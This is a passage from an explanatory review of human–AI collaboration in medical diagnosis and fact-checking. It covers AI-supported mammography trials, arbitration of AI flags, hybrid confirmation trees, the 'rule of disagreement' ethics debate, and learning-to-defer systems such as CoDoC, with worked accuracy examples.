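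Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report the final results for about 106,000 women, whom the researchers had assigned to the two groups at random:

| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

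Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that radiologists using the AI found more cancers without recalling more healthy women, and did 44% less reading. The interval cancer rate was 12% lower (82 cases against 93), but that difference could easily be due to chance, since the data are compatible with anything from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase. The researchers did show what they had set out to show, that the rate was not more than 20% higher.

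MASAI's sensitivity of 80.5% is not comparable with the 49.2% in the NHS study, because MASAI counted cancers found at screening and interval cancers but not next-round cancers. Most of the improvement in MASAI's sensitivity came from extra detections rather than fewer interval cancers. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* gives the detection rates as 6.4 per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without, an increase of 1.4. Interval cancers fell by only 0.2 per 1,000. The other extra cancers would have been found later, perhaps at the next screening, or never. Finding them early may have helped many of these women, but sensitivity would have risen by the same amount if it had helped none.

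Later screening rounds should help settle this, since a service that finds cancers early in one round should find fewer in the next one. Radiologists interviewed by Diagnostic Imaging (2026) pointed out that MASAI covered only one round. They also doubted that the results would apply directly in the United States, where one radiologist usually reads each scan.

Nobody has directly compared MASAI's design with arbitration using the same AI and the same women, so it is unclear whether radiologists make better use of an AI when they see its marks from the start than when they first see them while settling a disagreement. MASAI also introduced triage and marking together, so its results cannot show which of them helped. The trial is somewhat reassuring about automation bias, because specificity did not fall.

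### Whether it matters that the reader was an AI

Arbitrators might dismiss a correct flag because it came from a machine, and figures from ScreenTrustCAD, another Swedish study, seem to support this. Two radiologists and an AI read each scan, and the cases they flagged went to a consensus discussion. AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* reports that the discussion led to a recall for 14.2% of the scans flagged by a single radiologist and 4.6% of those flagged by the AI alone. Among the women recalled, 3.4% of those flagged by a single radiologist had cancer, compared with 22% of those flagged by the AI alone.

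Out of every 1,000 scans flagged by one radiologist, the panels recalled 142 women and found about five cancers. Out of every 1,000 flagged only by the AI, they recalled 46 women and found about ten. The panels seem to have demanded stronger evidence before acting on an AI's flag. Alternatively, the AI's flags may have been easier to sort, with many obvious false alarms and a few obvious cancers. The researchers planned to check how many of the women the panels did not recall later developed interval cancers, which would help distinguish between the two explanations.

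An experiment in Strasbourg tested the effect of telling radiologists whether a scan's first reader was a human or an AI. Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, gave four radiologists the scans of 220 women, 85 of whom had cancer. Each scan came with boxes drawn by a first reader, either a radiologist or an AI, and the boxes looked the same in both cases. For a random half of the scans, the researchers told the radiologists which kind of reader had drawn the boxes. The radiologists then made the final decision.

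When the first reader was an AI, the arbitrators corrected an error it had made in 19.1% of readings if they knew it was an AI and in 13.6% if they did not. Knowing the source made them usefully more critical. They also dismissed 13 cancers that the AI had correctly marked, but knowing the source made little difference to this, since they knew it in seven of these cases and not in the other six. They dismissed no cancers that a human first reader had marked.

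The 13 cancers were more likely dismissed because they were hard to see than because of prejudice against machines. If prejudice had been the cause, hiding the source should have prevented most of the dismissals. The cancers were mostly small masses or subtle asymmetries, with a median size of 11 mm. Thirteen cases are too few to rule out some effect of the label, and the radiologists lacked the earlier scans they would normally have had for comparison. The experiment also contained far more cancers than ordinary screening does, which may have made everyone more alert.

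The extra scrutiny did not make up for the AI's false alarms. Final decisions were right 80.8% of the time when the AI read first and 85.0% when a radiologist read first. Radiologists corrected 63% of the AI's false alarms about large calcium deposits but only 21% of those about benign masses, which look more like cancer.

### What would help arbitrators recognise a correct flag

An arbitrator who relies on her own reading of the images will accept the AI's flag when she can see the cancer too, but the AI could add most when she cannot, and looking more closely may not help her see it. Van Winkel, Sechopoulos and colleagues (2025), in *An Exploration of Discrepant Recalls Between AI and Human Readers*, asked 14 radiologists to examine 26 cancers on which an AI and earlier human readers had disagreed. The AI had flagged 11 that a human reader had missed. The radiologists rated these 11 as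 very likely to be malignant in only 32.5% of their assessments, and they often disagreed with one another.

Accepting every AI flag would not work well either. If the NHS arbitrators had upheld all 2,400 of the flags they overruled, they would have recalled about 25 women without cancer for each one with it, compared with four among the women the AI pathway did recall. Arbitrators need a way to tell which of the flags they doubt are worth acting on.

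A confidence score might do this. The Google tool calculated a score for every box it drew but did not show it to the readers, so a flag that barely crossed the threshold looked the same as a very strong one. Such scores can be informative. In the German study, none of the scans flagged only for calcium deposits and scored below 75 out of 100 showed cancer, although Lehnen and colleagues noticed this after the fact and would need to confirm it on new scans. An arbitrator would also need to know how often women with a given score had developed cancer when the human readers saw nothing wrong. A service can work this out only from a joint record with several years of follow-up.

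Three-quarters of the 93 women whose cancers the NHS arbitrators dismissed had an earlier scan on file, compared with half of all the women who went to arbitration in the AI pathway. The arbitrators may also have discounted the AI's advice because they saw no change since the earlier scan and knew that the AI had not used it. An AI that compared scans over time would remove this reason and would probably raise fewer false alarms.

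Warren and colleagues also suggest that the AI should state what kind of abnormality it has found and explain its answer better. This could help an arbitrator who is looking at the right place but for the wrong thing. It could also make wrong flags more convincing, as happened with the physicians who accepted more wrong answers from a language model when it cited a source. Feedback on outcomes carries less of that risk. The 22 readers had trained on 100 example cases with known outcomes, but only one of them had used AI before the study. In ordinary work, an arbitrator who dismisses a flag may never learn that the woman developed cancer two years later, unless the service reports outcomes back to its arbitrators.

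A service could also give arbitrators more than two choices. Warren and colleagues mention offering some women an earlier follow-up or a different kind of scan, which would suit cases where the AI is confident and the people see nothing. They also say a service might send the AI's most confident cases straight to recall without arbitration. The service would then be deferring to the AI for a small group of women, but only on whether they need further tests, which doctors would carry out and interpret.

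## A second person who breaks the tie

The NHS arbitrators saw the AI's boxes before they decided, and they overruled it on 93 women who had cancer. In a design called the hybrid confirmation tree, the person who settles a dispute does not see the AI's answer. A person and an AI judge the case separately. If they agree, their answer stands. If they differ, a second person judges the case from scratch, and their decision is final. When there are only two possible answers, this amounts to a majority vote of two people and a machine, in which the second person votes only if needed.

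*Confirmation trees* proposed the design in 2023 to improve accuracy while keeping people in control. Julian Berger and colleagues' later paper *The hybrid confirmation tree* works out how accurate the design should be, and their *Beyond AI advice* compares it with the advisor design. The tree needs no training data, and its final answer is always one that at least one person chose without the AI's influence.

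### How accurate the tree should be

Suppose each person is right with probability *a*, the machine is right with probability *b*, and all their errors are independent. The tree can then reach the right answer in three ways. The last column is for *a* = 80% and *b* = 85%.

| First person | Machine | Second person | Probability | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Not needed | *a* × *b* | 68.0% |
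| Right | Wrong | Right | *a* × (1 − *b*) × *a* | 9.6% |
| Wrong | Right | Right | (1 − *a*) × *b* × *a* | 13.6% |
| | | | Total | 91.2% |

The tree is more accurate than the person or the machine, and it needs a second person in only 29% of cases. A vote among three people, with the third joining only if the first two disagree, would be right 89.6% of the time and use an average of 2.32 people per case, compared with 1.29 for the tree.

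According to the formula, the tree is more accurate than a single person whenever the machine is right more than half the time, and more accurate than the three-person vote whenever the machine is more accurate than a person. If people are 80% accurate, the tree is also more accurate than the machine alone until the machine's accuracy reaches about 94%.

### When people and machines make the same mistakes

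Real results are worse because the person's and the machine's errors are correlated. Independent errors would produce 290 disputes in the 1,000-case example, but shared mistakes reduce the number to 250. If the second person settles 80% of the disputes correctly, the tree gets 900 cases right instead of 912.

The second person is also likely to make some of the same mistakes as the first. *The hybrid confirmation tree* models this by having the second person copy the first person's answer in a certain share of cases and judge independently in the rest. If the two are equally accurate, that share equals Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 when people agree only as often as chance predicts and 1 when they always agree. Applying the model to the 1,000 cases gives these results:

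| Kappa between the two people | Second person right when the first was right | Second person right when the first was wrong | Tree's right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 80% | 900 |
| 0.3 | 86% | 56% | 870 |
| 0.5 | 90% | 40% | 850 |

The more alike the two people are, the less often the second one corrects the first. With a kappa of 0.5, the tree does no better than the machine alone.

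The researchers also tried the tree on six sets of recorded human and machine judgments. Two were about skin cancer, two about geopolitical forecasting, one about deepfake videos and one about whether defendants would be rearrested. The tree beat a three-person vote in all six, by 2.3 to 10.4 percentage points, and used 28% to 44% fewer human judgments. It even beat votes among 15 people, probably because adding more people helps little when they tend to make the same mistakes.

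But the machine alone beat the tree in all six tasks, even at predicting rearrests, where it was only slightly more accurate than a person. An organisation that cared only about accuracy would have done best to follow the machine every time. For these tasks, the tree makes sense only if the organisation wants a person to choose each answer, or does not trust the machine to stay as accurate as it was in testing.

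An organisation can also adjust which errors the tree makes by changing how readily the machine flags a case. If the machine flagged everything, one person's "yes" would be enough for a positive decision. If it flagged nothing, both people would have to say "yes", as the EU's AI Act will require for face matches. Settings between these extremes let a service miss fewer cancers, for example, in return for more false alarms.

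### The tree compared with advice

*Beyond AI advice* compares the tree with the advisor design on ten data sets with a total of more than 41,000 human judgments. In four of the data sets, doctors diagnosed skin cancer and bowel lesions. In the other six, mostly laypeople judged deepfakes, news headlines, online reviews and the risk of rearrest.

In these studies, the researchers simulated the tie-breaking using answers people had given without AI. They formed every possible pair of people who had judged the same case and calculated how often the tree would have been right. They then compared this with the accuracy of people who had seen the AI's advice.

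The tree did better in all ten data sets, by between 0.2 and 6.6 percentage points. The pooled gain was 4.45 points, with a 95% interval of 3.73 to 5.27. More than half of the cases came from the rearrest study, whose gain of 5.8 points raises the pooled figure. A simple average of the ten gains is 3.4 points. In four data sets, the gain was too uncertain to rule out no difference.

Two of the data sets seem to come from the study in which endoscopists and their AI tool were more accurate together than either was alone. Even there, the tree would have added about two points for the experts and one for the less experienced endoscopists, although the one-point gain could be due to chance.

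The tree needed a tie-breaker in anywhere from 22% of cases for book reviews to 49% for spotting fake hotel reviews, though the paper's table gives a lower rate of 20% for the expert endoscopists. The advisor design used only one person per case, so some of the tree's advantage may come from the extra human labour. A fairer test, which the study does not include, would give the advisor design the same amount of extra help, perhaps by having a second advised person review cases where the first rejected the AI's answer.

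The type of error matters too. The tree identified more of the positive cases, such as cancers and deepfakes, in all ten data sets, but more of the negative cases in only five.

The tree also depends on who breaks the tie. For the five studies in which the same people judged cases with and without advice, the researchers ranked participants by their unaided accuracy and divided them into three groups. These are the tree's gains over the advisor design, in percentage points:

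| First person | Weak tie-breaker | Average tie-breaker | Strong tie-breaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | −1.0 | +9.3 | +17.0 |
| Average | −3.3 | +3.3 | +9.7 |
| Strong | −2.9 | +2.1 | +5.6 |

A hospital would do better to have junior doctors judge first and senior doctors break ties than the other way round. The benefit is probably smaller than the table shows, because the researchers used the same answers to rank people and to simulate the tie-breaks. Someone who was lucky on those cases would be ranked as strong, and the same luck would then make the tree look better.

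### Why tie-breakers did better than advised people

When an advised person and the AI disagreed, the person usually kept their own answer. The tie-breaker had no earlier answer to defend and often reached the same conclusion as the AI independently. The researchers estimated these average rates across the ten data sets:

| | AI right in the dispute | AI wrong in the dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Advised person adopts the AI's answer | 34% | 20% |
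| Tie-breaker gives the same answer as the AI | 71% | 53% |

Tie-breakers were right more often when the AI was right (71% against 34%) and less often when it was wrong (47% against 80%). Because the AI was right in about three-fifths of the disputes, the gain was larger than the loss.

In the 1,000-case example, the AI is right in 150 disputes and wrong in 100. A person advised by the AI would settle 51 of the 150 and 80 of the 100 correctly. With the 700 cases that both got right from the start, that makes 831 right answers. A tie-breaker would settle about 107 of the 150 and 47 of the 100 correctly, for a total of 854. The machine alone gets 850 right, so the tree achieves complementarity by only four cases.

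*Beyond AI advice* found that people had difficulty telling right advice from wrong and also took too little advice. The average rates suggest that taking too little mattered more. Advised people adopted right answers 14 percentage points more often than wrong ones, only slightly less than the 18-point gap for tie-breakers. If advised people had changed their minds more often, adopting 71% of the AI's right answers and 57% of its wrong ones, the gap would still have been 14 points, but they would have got about 850 of the 1,000 cases right, nearly matching the tree.

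*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) reports similar reluctance in an online fact-checking experiment. People responded too little to the AI's predictions, largely because they were overconfident about their own information. They also made less effort when the AI seemed confident, which a tie-breaker who never sees its prediction could not do.

The 34% and 80% are rough estimates, because in four of the ten data sets, different people worked with and without the AI. For those sets, the researchers had to infer how often advice changed someone's mind by comparing the groups.

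The tie-breakers' 47% is surprisingly low, since the first person got all of those cases right. In the copying model, a tie-breaker should do better than usual when the first person was right. The most likely explanation is that the cases the AI gets wrong are also hard for most people, and the first person was one of the few who got them right. The model leaves this out because it links the tie-breaker's errors to the first person's but not directly to the machine's.

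With these rates, the tree beats the advisor design only when the AI is right in more than about 47% of disputes. The AI tool for children's fractures would have been well below that, since it was usually wrong when most of the radiologists contradicted it. Tie-breakers there would probably have done better than 47%, but a second radiologist would have added little to the first.

A tie-breaker is also less useful when the AI can detect something that people can't, as with some of the breast cancers that an AI flagged and human readers missed. A second radiologist who looked at such a scan without the AI's marks would probably miss the cancer too.

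Real tie-breakers may also behave differently from simulated ones. If a hospital calls them only for disputes, they will know that a colleague's answer differed from the AI's in every case they see. This might make them more careful, or lead them to guess which answer came from the AI. The hospital could hide the reason for the call by mixing in some undisputed cases, but this would add work.

### When the AI explains its answer

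Developers often try to improve the advisor design by having the AI explain its advice, for instance by highlighting the words or parts of an image that influenced it. Four of the ten data sets included such explanations, in 16 versions. Compared with the advisor design with explanations, the tree was more accurate in 11 cases, about equal in two and less accurate in three.

This result is a little weaker than it sounds. The tree's largest wins were in the three of the 11 where people saw an explanation but not the AI's answer, which is hardly advice in the usual sense. In another four, the chance that the tree was more than one percentage point better was only 51% to 55%.

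When dermatologists diagnosed skin cancer, adding explanations to the advice did not improve their accuracy, while the tree improved accuracy by about three points over advice with explanations. This is one of the more useful comparisons because it tested professionals on their own kind of work.

All three losses came from a study in which people tried to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. People alone were right 51.1% of the time, and the AI was right 87% of the time. Having a second person break the tie was therefore little better than tossing a coin, which wastes most of the benefit of such an accurate AI.

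The tree had beaten plain advice on this task by 6.6 points, but it lost by 6.0 when people also saw a statement of the AI's accuracy. The statement presumably persuaded them to accept more of the advice. If so, an organisation whose AI is much better than its staff could get more right answers by telling them so than by hiring tie-breakers.

But this is safe only while the AI stays accurate. Many participants in the heart-sound study kept following an AI with a high advertised accuracy after it had failed. A tie-breaker who never sees the AI's answer can't be misled in this way. If the AI broke down completely, the tree's decisions would still suffer, because a case would never reach the second person when the first person agreed with the machine's wrong answer. If people are right 80% of the time, a machine that was always wrong would reduce the tree's accuracy to 64%, since both people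 would have to be right. But disputes would rise from 29% of cases to 80%, so the hospital would almost certainly notice.

### The rule of disagreement

Responsibility, as well as accuracy, can be a reason to call a second person. *Responsibility, second opinions and peer-disagreement* (Kempt and Nagel, 2021) presents a similar design based on who can take responsibility for a diagnosis. Under its "rule of disagreement", a doctor can go ahead if an AI confirms her diagnosis, but must get another doctor's opinion if the AI contradicts it.

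The argument starts with two doctors who disagree. Both are experts of equal standing, so the doctor in charge needs a good reason to reject her colleague's diagnosis. They can compare their reasons, and one may persuade the other or they may decide to do more tests.

An AI cannot take part in this exchange. Some tools show which features of a case influenced the AI's output, but Kempt and Nagel argue that the doctor still has to supply the medical reasoning herself. She is responsible for the result even though she can't confirm the AI's diagnosis if she accepts it, or fully explain where it went wrong if she rejects it.

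Kempt and Nagel argue that the AI's better record is not enough reason for her to follow it, because a good record does not explain the diagnosis of this particular patient. Following the AI would decide the dispute without resolving it, and if the diagnosis turned out to be wrong, no one who could answer for it would have made it. They compare the AI to a colleague with an excellent record who gives a different diagnosis and dies before discussing it. They think the doctor in charge should not simply adopt that colleague's diagnosis.

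The comparison supports asking someone else, but it doesn't show that the colleague's record is irrelevant. If he had nearly always been right in past disagreements and nobody else was available, acting on his diagnosis might be the responsible choice. Kempt and Nagel take a similar view of places without doctors, where they think the need for care outweighs the risk that an AI will misdiagnose a patient.

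Unlike the tree, the rule does not require the second doctor to judge without seeing the AI's answer. The two doctors can discuss the case, and the doctor in charge remains responsible for the diagnosis. If the second doctor sides with the AI, the first doctor disagrees with a colleague who can give reasons for their view. At the tie-breakers' rates, this would happen in about 160 of the 250 disputes in the 1,000-case example.

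Some conflicts need no second opinion. *I'm afraid I can't let you do that, Doctor* (Kempt, Heilinger and Nagel, 2022) describes a doctor who uses an AI while diagnosing three breast cancer patients. The doctor has copied the first patient's treatment history wrongly, and the AI has misread the second patient's images. Correcting these errors settles both conflicts. The third case is the only real disagreement, because the doctor sees no cancer, the AI indicates an early tumour and both readings are defensible.

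Looking for simple errors before calling a colleague makes sense, but a doctor who is sure of her own diagnosis may be too quick to decide that the AI has malfunctioned. If she can avoid a second opinion by reporting a malfunction, the rule will fail in the cases where she is confident and wrong. A hospital could reduce this risk by requiring evidence of the fault, such as a misread image.

### Whether agreement needs checking too

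Jongsma and Sand (2022), in *Agree to disagree*, accept that doctors can't exchange reasons with an AI, but object that this is just as much of a problem when the AI agrees. Two doctors can reach the same diagnosis for different reasons or by coincidence, and they find out only by talking. A doctor can't do this with an AI, so when it agrees with her, she can't be sure that it has confirmed her diagnosis.

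Jongsma and Sand argue that if an unexplained disagreement calls for a second doctor, so does an unexplained agreement. Every patient would then need two doctors as well as the AI, and diagnosis would take longer than before. They think this may be a considerable reason to reject the rule. They suggest making AI systems easier to interpret and training doctors to notice when a system becomes less accurate or receives poor data. They also concede that the lack of an explanation seems less worrying in fairly simple tasks, such as diagnosing skin cancer by its appearance.

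Agreement between the person and the machine can mislead, but it is still evidence that they are right. In the 1,000-case example, they agree on 750 cases and are right in 700 of them, or 93%. When they disagree, the person is right only 40% of the time, so a second opinion is far more likely to correct an error in a disputed case. Getting a second opinion on every case would require another 750 readings to look for 50 errors, and the second doctor would probably make some of the same mistakes.

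Jongsma and Sand could reply that they are concerned with justification, and that good odds across many patients do not justify a diagnosis for one patient. But a doctor who has examined the patient and reached her own diagnosis can already explain her reasons, so she doesn't need the AI's as well when it agrees with her. When it disagrees, she has to account for evidence against her view.

This defence works only if she forms her view before seeing the AI's. Kempt and Nagel acknowledge in a blog post about their rule, *Meeting the challenges of using automated second opinions*, that a doctor might look at the AI's diagnosis first and then work backwards to one that fits. They suggest building systems that respond only after the doctor has given a diagnosis, and appealing to doctors' professional ethics. Building the delay into the system is more dependable, because a doctor who has read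 the AI's answer first may never record a disagreement, and the hospital would then have no reason to call a second doctor.

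## Systems that learn which cases to hand to a person

In the hybrid confirmation tree, at least one person judges every case. Deferral saves much of that work. A rule first assigns each case to either a person or the machine, so many cases never reach a person.

One medical example is CoDoC (Complementarity-Driven Deferral to Clinical Workflow), from Google DeepMind and Google Research. Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2022) described an early version in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral*, and *Nature Medicine* published the final paper in July 2023. CoDoC is an add-on that works with a hospital's existing diagnostic AI without changing it.

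### How CoDoC chooses who decides

The hospital starts with past cases and collects the AI's confidence score, the clinician's decision and the true outcome (for instance, from a biopsy) for each one. The confidence score runs from 0 (certain there is no disease) to 1 (certain there is). CoDoC does not need the images.

CoDoC uses these records to estimate how often the clinician and the AI were right at each score. Few patients have exactly the same score, so it smooths the estimates by also using patients with similar scores.

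It then compares the clinician and the AI at every score, using what the paper calls an advantage function. The clinician decides at scores where the function is positive, meaning the clinician has done better, and the AI decides where it is negative. The bands meet at the scores where the function crosses zero. The simplest case has three bands: the AI rules out disease at low scores, the clinician decides in the middle, and the AI reports disease at high scores. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* calls this pattern decision-referral triage, to distinguish it from designs in which the AI only clears scans at the low end. The hospital also chooses how much weight to give a missed disease relative to a false alarm, which moves the edges of the bands.

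The AI scores each new scan. If the score falls in one of the AI's bands, the AI's answer is final. Otherwise, clinicians read the scan in their usual way, without the AI.

An older method tried many possible edges and kept those that worked best on past cases. With little data, many choices do equally well on past cases, and it is unclear which will work on new ones. Dvijotham and colleagues found that smoothing helped in a small American data set but made almost no difference in large ones. According to Google DeepMind's *Developing reliable AI tools for healthcare*, a few hundred examples are typically enough, but the British version used 60,755 past cases with 1,198 cancers.

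### Results on mammograms and chest X-rays

All the tests were retrospective. The researchers applied the rule to old records and worked out which decisions would have followed, so no patient's care depended on it. These are some of the results, with sensitivity before specificity:

| Test | Clinicians alone | AI alone | With CoDoC |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK mammograms, deferring to double reading, set for fewer false alarms | 67.6% / 96.1% | 64.9% / 93.9% | 68.3% / 96.9% |
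| UK mammograms, deferring to double reading, set for more cancers | 67.6% / 96.1% | 64.9% / 93.9% | 71.0% / 95.1% |
| US mammograms, second data set | 96.7% / 84.5% | 86.7% / 70.0% | 96.7% / 90.9% |
| Tuberculosis, AI product 1 | 89.4% / 62.4% | 90.9% / 65.6% | 90.5% / 68.3% |
| Tuberculosis, AI product 3 | 89.4% / 62.4% | 89.7% / 62.7% | 89.2% / 67.7% |
| Tuberculosis, AI product 5 | 89.4% / 62.4% | 92.8% / 69.1% | 91.8% / 71.7% |

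The UK test covered 25,856 women, 414 of whom had a confirmed cancer within 39 months. With the first setting, CoDoC would have spared about 200 women a false alarm compared with ordinary double reading, and found about three more cancers. The paper reports a 25% cut in false alarms, although the specificities in the table imply about 20%. With the second setting, CoDoC would have found about 14 more cancers but also raised about 250 more false alarms. The paper counts this as no loss of specificity because it allows a margin of five percentage points.

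The system reduced human work more than it improved accuracy. With the first setting, human readings fell from 2.1 per woman to 0.7.

The results on the second US data set look even better, but its test half contained only about 30 cancers. The data set also had a higher share of cancers than ordinary American screening.

The tuberculosis records came from 23,954 people at three screening centres in Dhaka, Bangladesh. The X-ray determined who should have a more expensive sputum test. All five commercial AI products did better than the radiologists, yet deferring some cases to those radiologists still reduced false alarms by roughly 5% to 15% for three of the products. So an expert who is worse overall can still be worth consulting about some cases.

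For the other two products, specificity rose but sensitivity fell, and the combination was no better than the AI alone. The researchers then checked whether any rule based on these products' scores could have helped. They allowed up to ten separate score ranges in which the clinician would decide, and fitted them directly to the test cases. Fitting to test cases normally inflates results, but even then the gain was almost zero. A hospital can run the same check on its own records before buying a deferral system.

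### Learning to defer

CoDoC solves a restricted version of a more general problem. Since the 1950s, researchers have built models that can withhold an answer when their confidence is low. The usual method gives the model a fixed penalty for each case it passes on, which treats whoever receives the case as equally reliable every time. In *Predict Responsibly*, Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) replaced the fixed penalty with the loss from the decision-maker's answer and named the approach "learning to defer".

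The aim is to choose a predictor and an assignment rule together so as to minimise the expected loss of the whole system:

expected loss = E{(1 − *r*) × *M* + *r* × *H*}

Here *r* is 0 if the rule gives a case to the machine and 1 if it gives it to the human. *M* is the loss from the machine's answer, *H* is the loss from the human's, and E means the average over all cases. If only accuracy matters, each loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. A hospital could instead give a missed cancer a larger loss, or increase *H* to account for the doctor's time.

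Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, prove that when all errors count equally, the best rule is to give a case to the person whenever the person is at least as likely as the machine to be right about it. The difficulty is estimating those two probabilities before anyone has judged the case.

Suppose the machine in the 1,000-case example gives each case a score, and the cases divide into three bands like this:

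| Machine's score | Cases | Machine right | Human right | Who should decide | Right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 550 | 530 | 460 | Machine | 530 |
| Middle | 250 | 140 | 185 | Human | 185 |
| High | 200 | 180 | 155 | Machine | 180 |
| Total | 1,000 | 850 | 800 | | 895 |

The system gets 895 of the 1,000 cases right, compared with 800 for the human alone and 850 for the machine alone. The human judges only 250 of the cases. The hybrid confirmation tree would need 1,250 human judgments, one for each case and 250 more to settle disputes.

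The formula also allows the predictor to change, which CoDoC does not do. Mozannar and Sontag give an example with two groups of patients and a model that can only separate the sick from the healthy with a straight line. The expert is perfect on the larger group. A model trained on everyone fits neither group well, so developers should train it for the smaller group and send the larger one to the expert, even though this makes the model worse on its own. Hospitals can rarely do this, because regulators often require a diagnostic product to stay fixed and its maker may not share the data or code needed to retrain it.

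### Why the machine's confidence is not enough

Choosing which cases to pass on requires the human's record as well as the machine's uncertainty. Passing on only the cases in which the machine is unsure would work in the table. But if the human were right in only 120 of the 250 middle cases, passing them on would reduce the total correct to 830, fewer than the machine gets right alone, and the machine's scores would be the same as before.

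Madras and colleagues describe how a model that is poor at recognising melanomas without pigment could pass them all to a doctor who is even worse at it. A model may also make the reverse mistake and keep a case because it is confident, even though the doctor knows the illness well.

The assignment rule needs a record of how the machine and the human each answered the same cases. The machine's past accuracy shows where it makes mistakes, but only the human's answers can show whether the human would have done better. Cases that the machine handles confidently have to be included, since the record must also show that the human is not needed there.

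Despite this record, CoDoC's rule is crude. It uses only the AI's score, so it treats two patients with a score of 0.5 alike even if the clinician would find one easy and the other hard. In the UK data, it deferred to the clinician more often for women over 70, for whom the AI was less reliable, even though age was not an input. It recovered much of the specificity the AI had lost for that group, but it did not beat the human reader.

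Some systems use only the AI's confidence to decide which cases to hand to a person. *Real-world evaluation of an OCT-based AI decision-support system* (2026) tested an AI that assesses eye scans for signs that a patient needs an injection. In an exploratory analysis, the researchers sent a scan to human review if the AI's score implied a 20% to 80% chance that the patient needed an injection. This removed 89 of the 412 scans. The AI had got 36 of those 89 (40%) wrong, out of 61 errors in total, and it was right on 92.3% of the remaining scans. Whether the referral helps depends on how well the reviewers assess the 89 scans.

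### Handing uncertain items to assisted raters

More recent work applies the idea to checking the output of language models. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, had people and an AI judge whether 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini were accurate. They ran the AI 50 times on each sentence and measured its confidence as the share of valid runs that gave the most common verdict. When its confidence was 62% or lower, people decided instead.

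This handed 280 sentences to people. On those, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and the majority verdict of several people was right 71.3% of the time. Accuracy on the full set was 80.6% for people alone, 87.7% for the AI alone and 89.3% for the two combined. The researchers picked a threshold that worked especially well on these sentences, so the gain might be a little smaller on new ones.

They also tested nine ways for the AI to help raters with the sentences it was unsure about. The only one that clearly worked was showing the search results and quotations the AI had found without its reasoning or verdict. When the AI's hidden verdict was right, individual raters with this help were right 79.3% of the time, compared with 71.3% for raters without help. When the AI's verdict was wrong, the help did no detectable harm (64.0% against 61.5%). Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict made raters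 follow its mistakes.

With evidence-assisted raters, accuracy on the full set reached 91.3%. Some of that improvement may be due to practice, because the assisted ratings came from a later round that earlier participants could join. By an even later round, individual raters without help had improved from 75.1% to 82.7% on the full set, and the evidence no longer made a significant difference. Showing them the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence now made them less accurate than no help. Deferral without assistance still worked, with 90.3% accuracy.

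The approach does not work on every task. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues tried it with OpenAI's GPT-5-mini on 952 questions about specialist knowledge, long documents, factual accuracy and deception. The best rule got 69.3% right, compared with 68.9% for the AI alone. The study was much too small to distinguish this difference of about four questions from chance.

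On 8.9% of the questions, the people were right and the AI was wrong, so handing exactly those questions to people would have added almost nine percentage points to the AI's accuracy. The AI's confidence did not identify them, because it was about as confident when wrong as when right. On the deception questions, its confidence was no better than chance at showing which answers were wrong. Xu and colleagues conclude that the main obstacle is finding the cases where people are needed, more than people's accuracy at the task.

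### When the clinician, the AI or the patients change

An assignment rule reflects how reliable the human and the machine were when the data was collected. In the example, the human gets 185 of the middle cases right. If tiredness reduced that to 130, the system would get 840 cases right in total, and the hospital would do better to let the machine decide every case.

An expert's accuracy can change over time. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms in which specificity was 83% early in the morning and 72% late in the morning. They built a rule for deciding which cases to hand to the expert that accounts for these changes and, where it is known, whether the expert's recent answers were right.

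They tested it on an image-labelling task with simulated experts whose accuracy followed that of real people. One person became much less accurate after about 30 of 50 images. With a fixed rule, the system kept sending images to the simulated expert as before and got 90.4% right. With the adaptive rule, it kept more images for the machine and got 93.7% right. The gain was similar when the researchers replayed that person's real answers. For chest X-rays, they simulated a radiologist who tires over the working week. The adaptive rule again did better, but the researchers had exaggerated the tiredness to make the methods easier to compare.

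Most of the benefit came from learning the usual pattern of decline in advance. Withholding all feedback on the expert's answers reduced performance in the image task by at most 0.36 percentage points. Feedback was more useful when the expert's accuracy dropped unexpectedly.

A system learns about an expert only from the cases it defers to them. If it estimates that a doctor is tired and stops sending her cases, it gets no evidence of whether she has recovered. Mou and colleagues suggest occasionally deferring a case to check. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) studies rules that keep learning as the experts' accuracy and availability change. The records such systems keep about experts could also help an employer monitor individual doctors, and Mou and colleagues recommend using them only to assign cases.

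In the UK data, CoDoC improved the sensitivity or specificity of every new clinician, meaning those whose past decisions had not been used to set the bands. However, these readings came from ordinary work, with its usual mix of easy and hard scans. A radiologist who received only the scans that the AI could not settle might become more careful or tire sooner.

The AI was noticeably less accurate at an American screening centre whose patients were new to it. CoDoC still beat both the AI and the centre's radiologists, with specificity 3.2 percentage points higher than the radiologists' at one setting, after the researchers set new bands using thousands of cases from that centre. This shows that a hospital can adapt the rule with local data, but not that bands set at one hospital will work at another.

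A software update can also make the bands obsolete, since the new version may give the same scan a different score. This is the easiest change to handle, because the hospital can run the new version on its old scans and reuse the clinicians' readings. If the clinicians have changed, the hospital needs new readings.

### The disagreements nobody sees

Unlike arbitration, deferral gets only one judgment on most cases, so it avoids disagreements instead of settling them. In the three-band example, the machine decides 750 cases alone. A human who also read them would disagree with the machine 145 times and be right 25 times. Under deferral, those 25 errors go uncorrected, and nobody knows that a human would have objected. The hospital also avoids 120 disputes in which the human would have been wrong.

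Many cases may never reach a person. *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* (2026) reviews studies in which AI sorted chest X-rays and finds that, on average, it could handle 42.3% of them without a radiologist.

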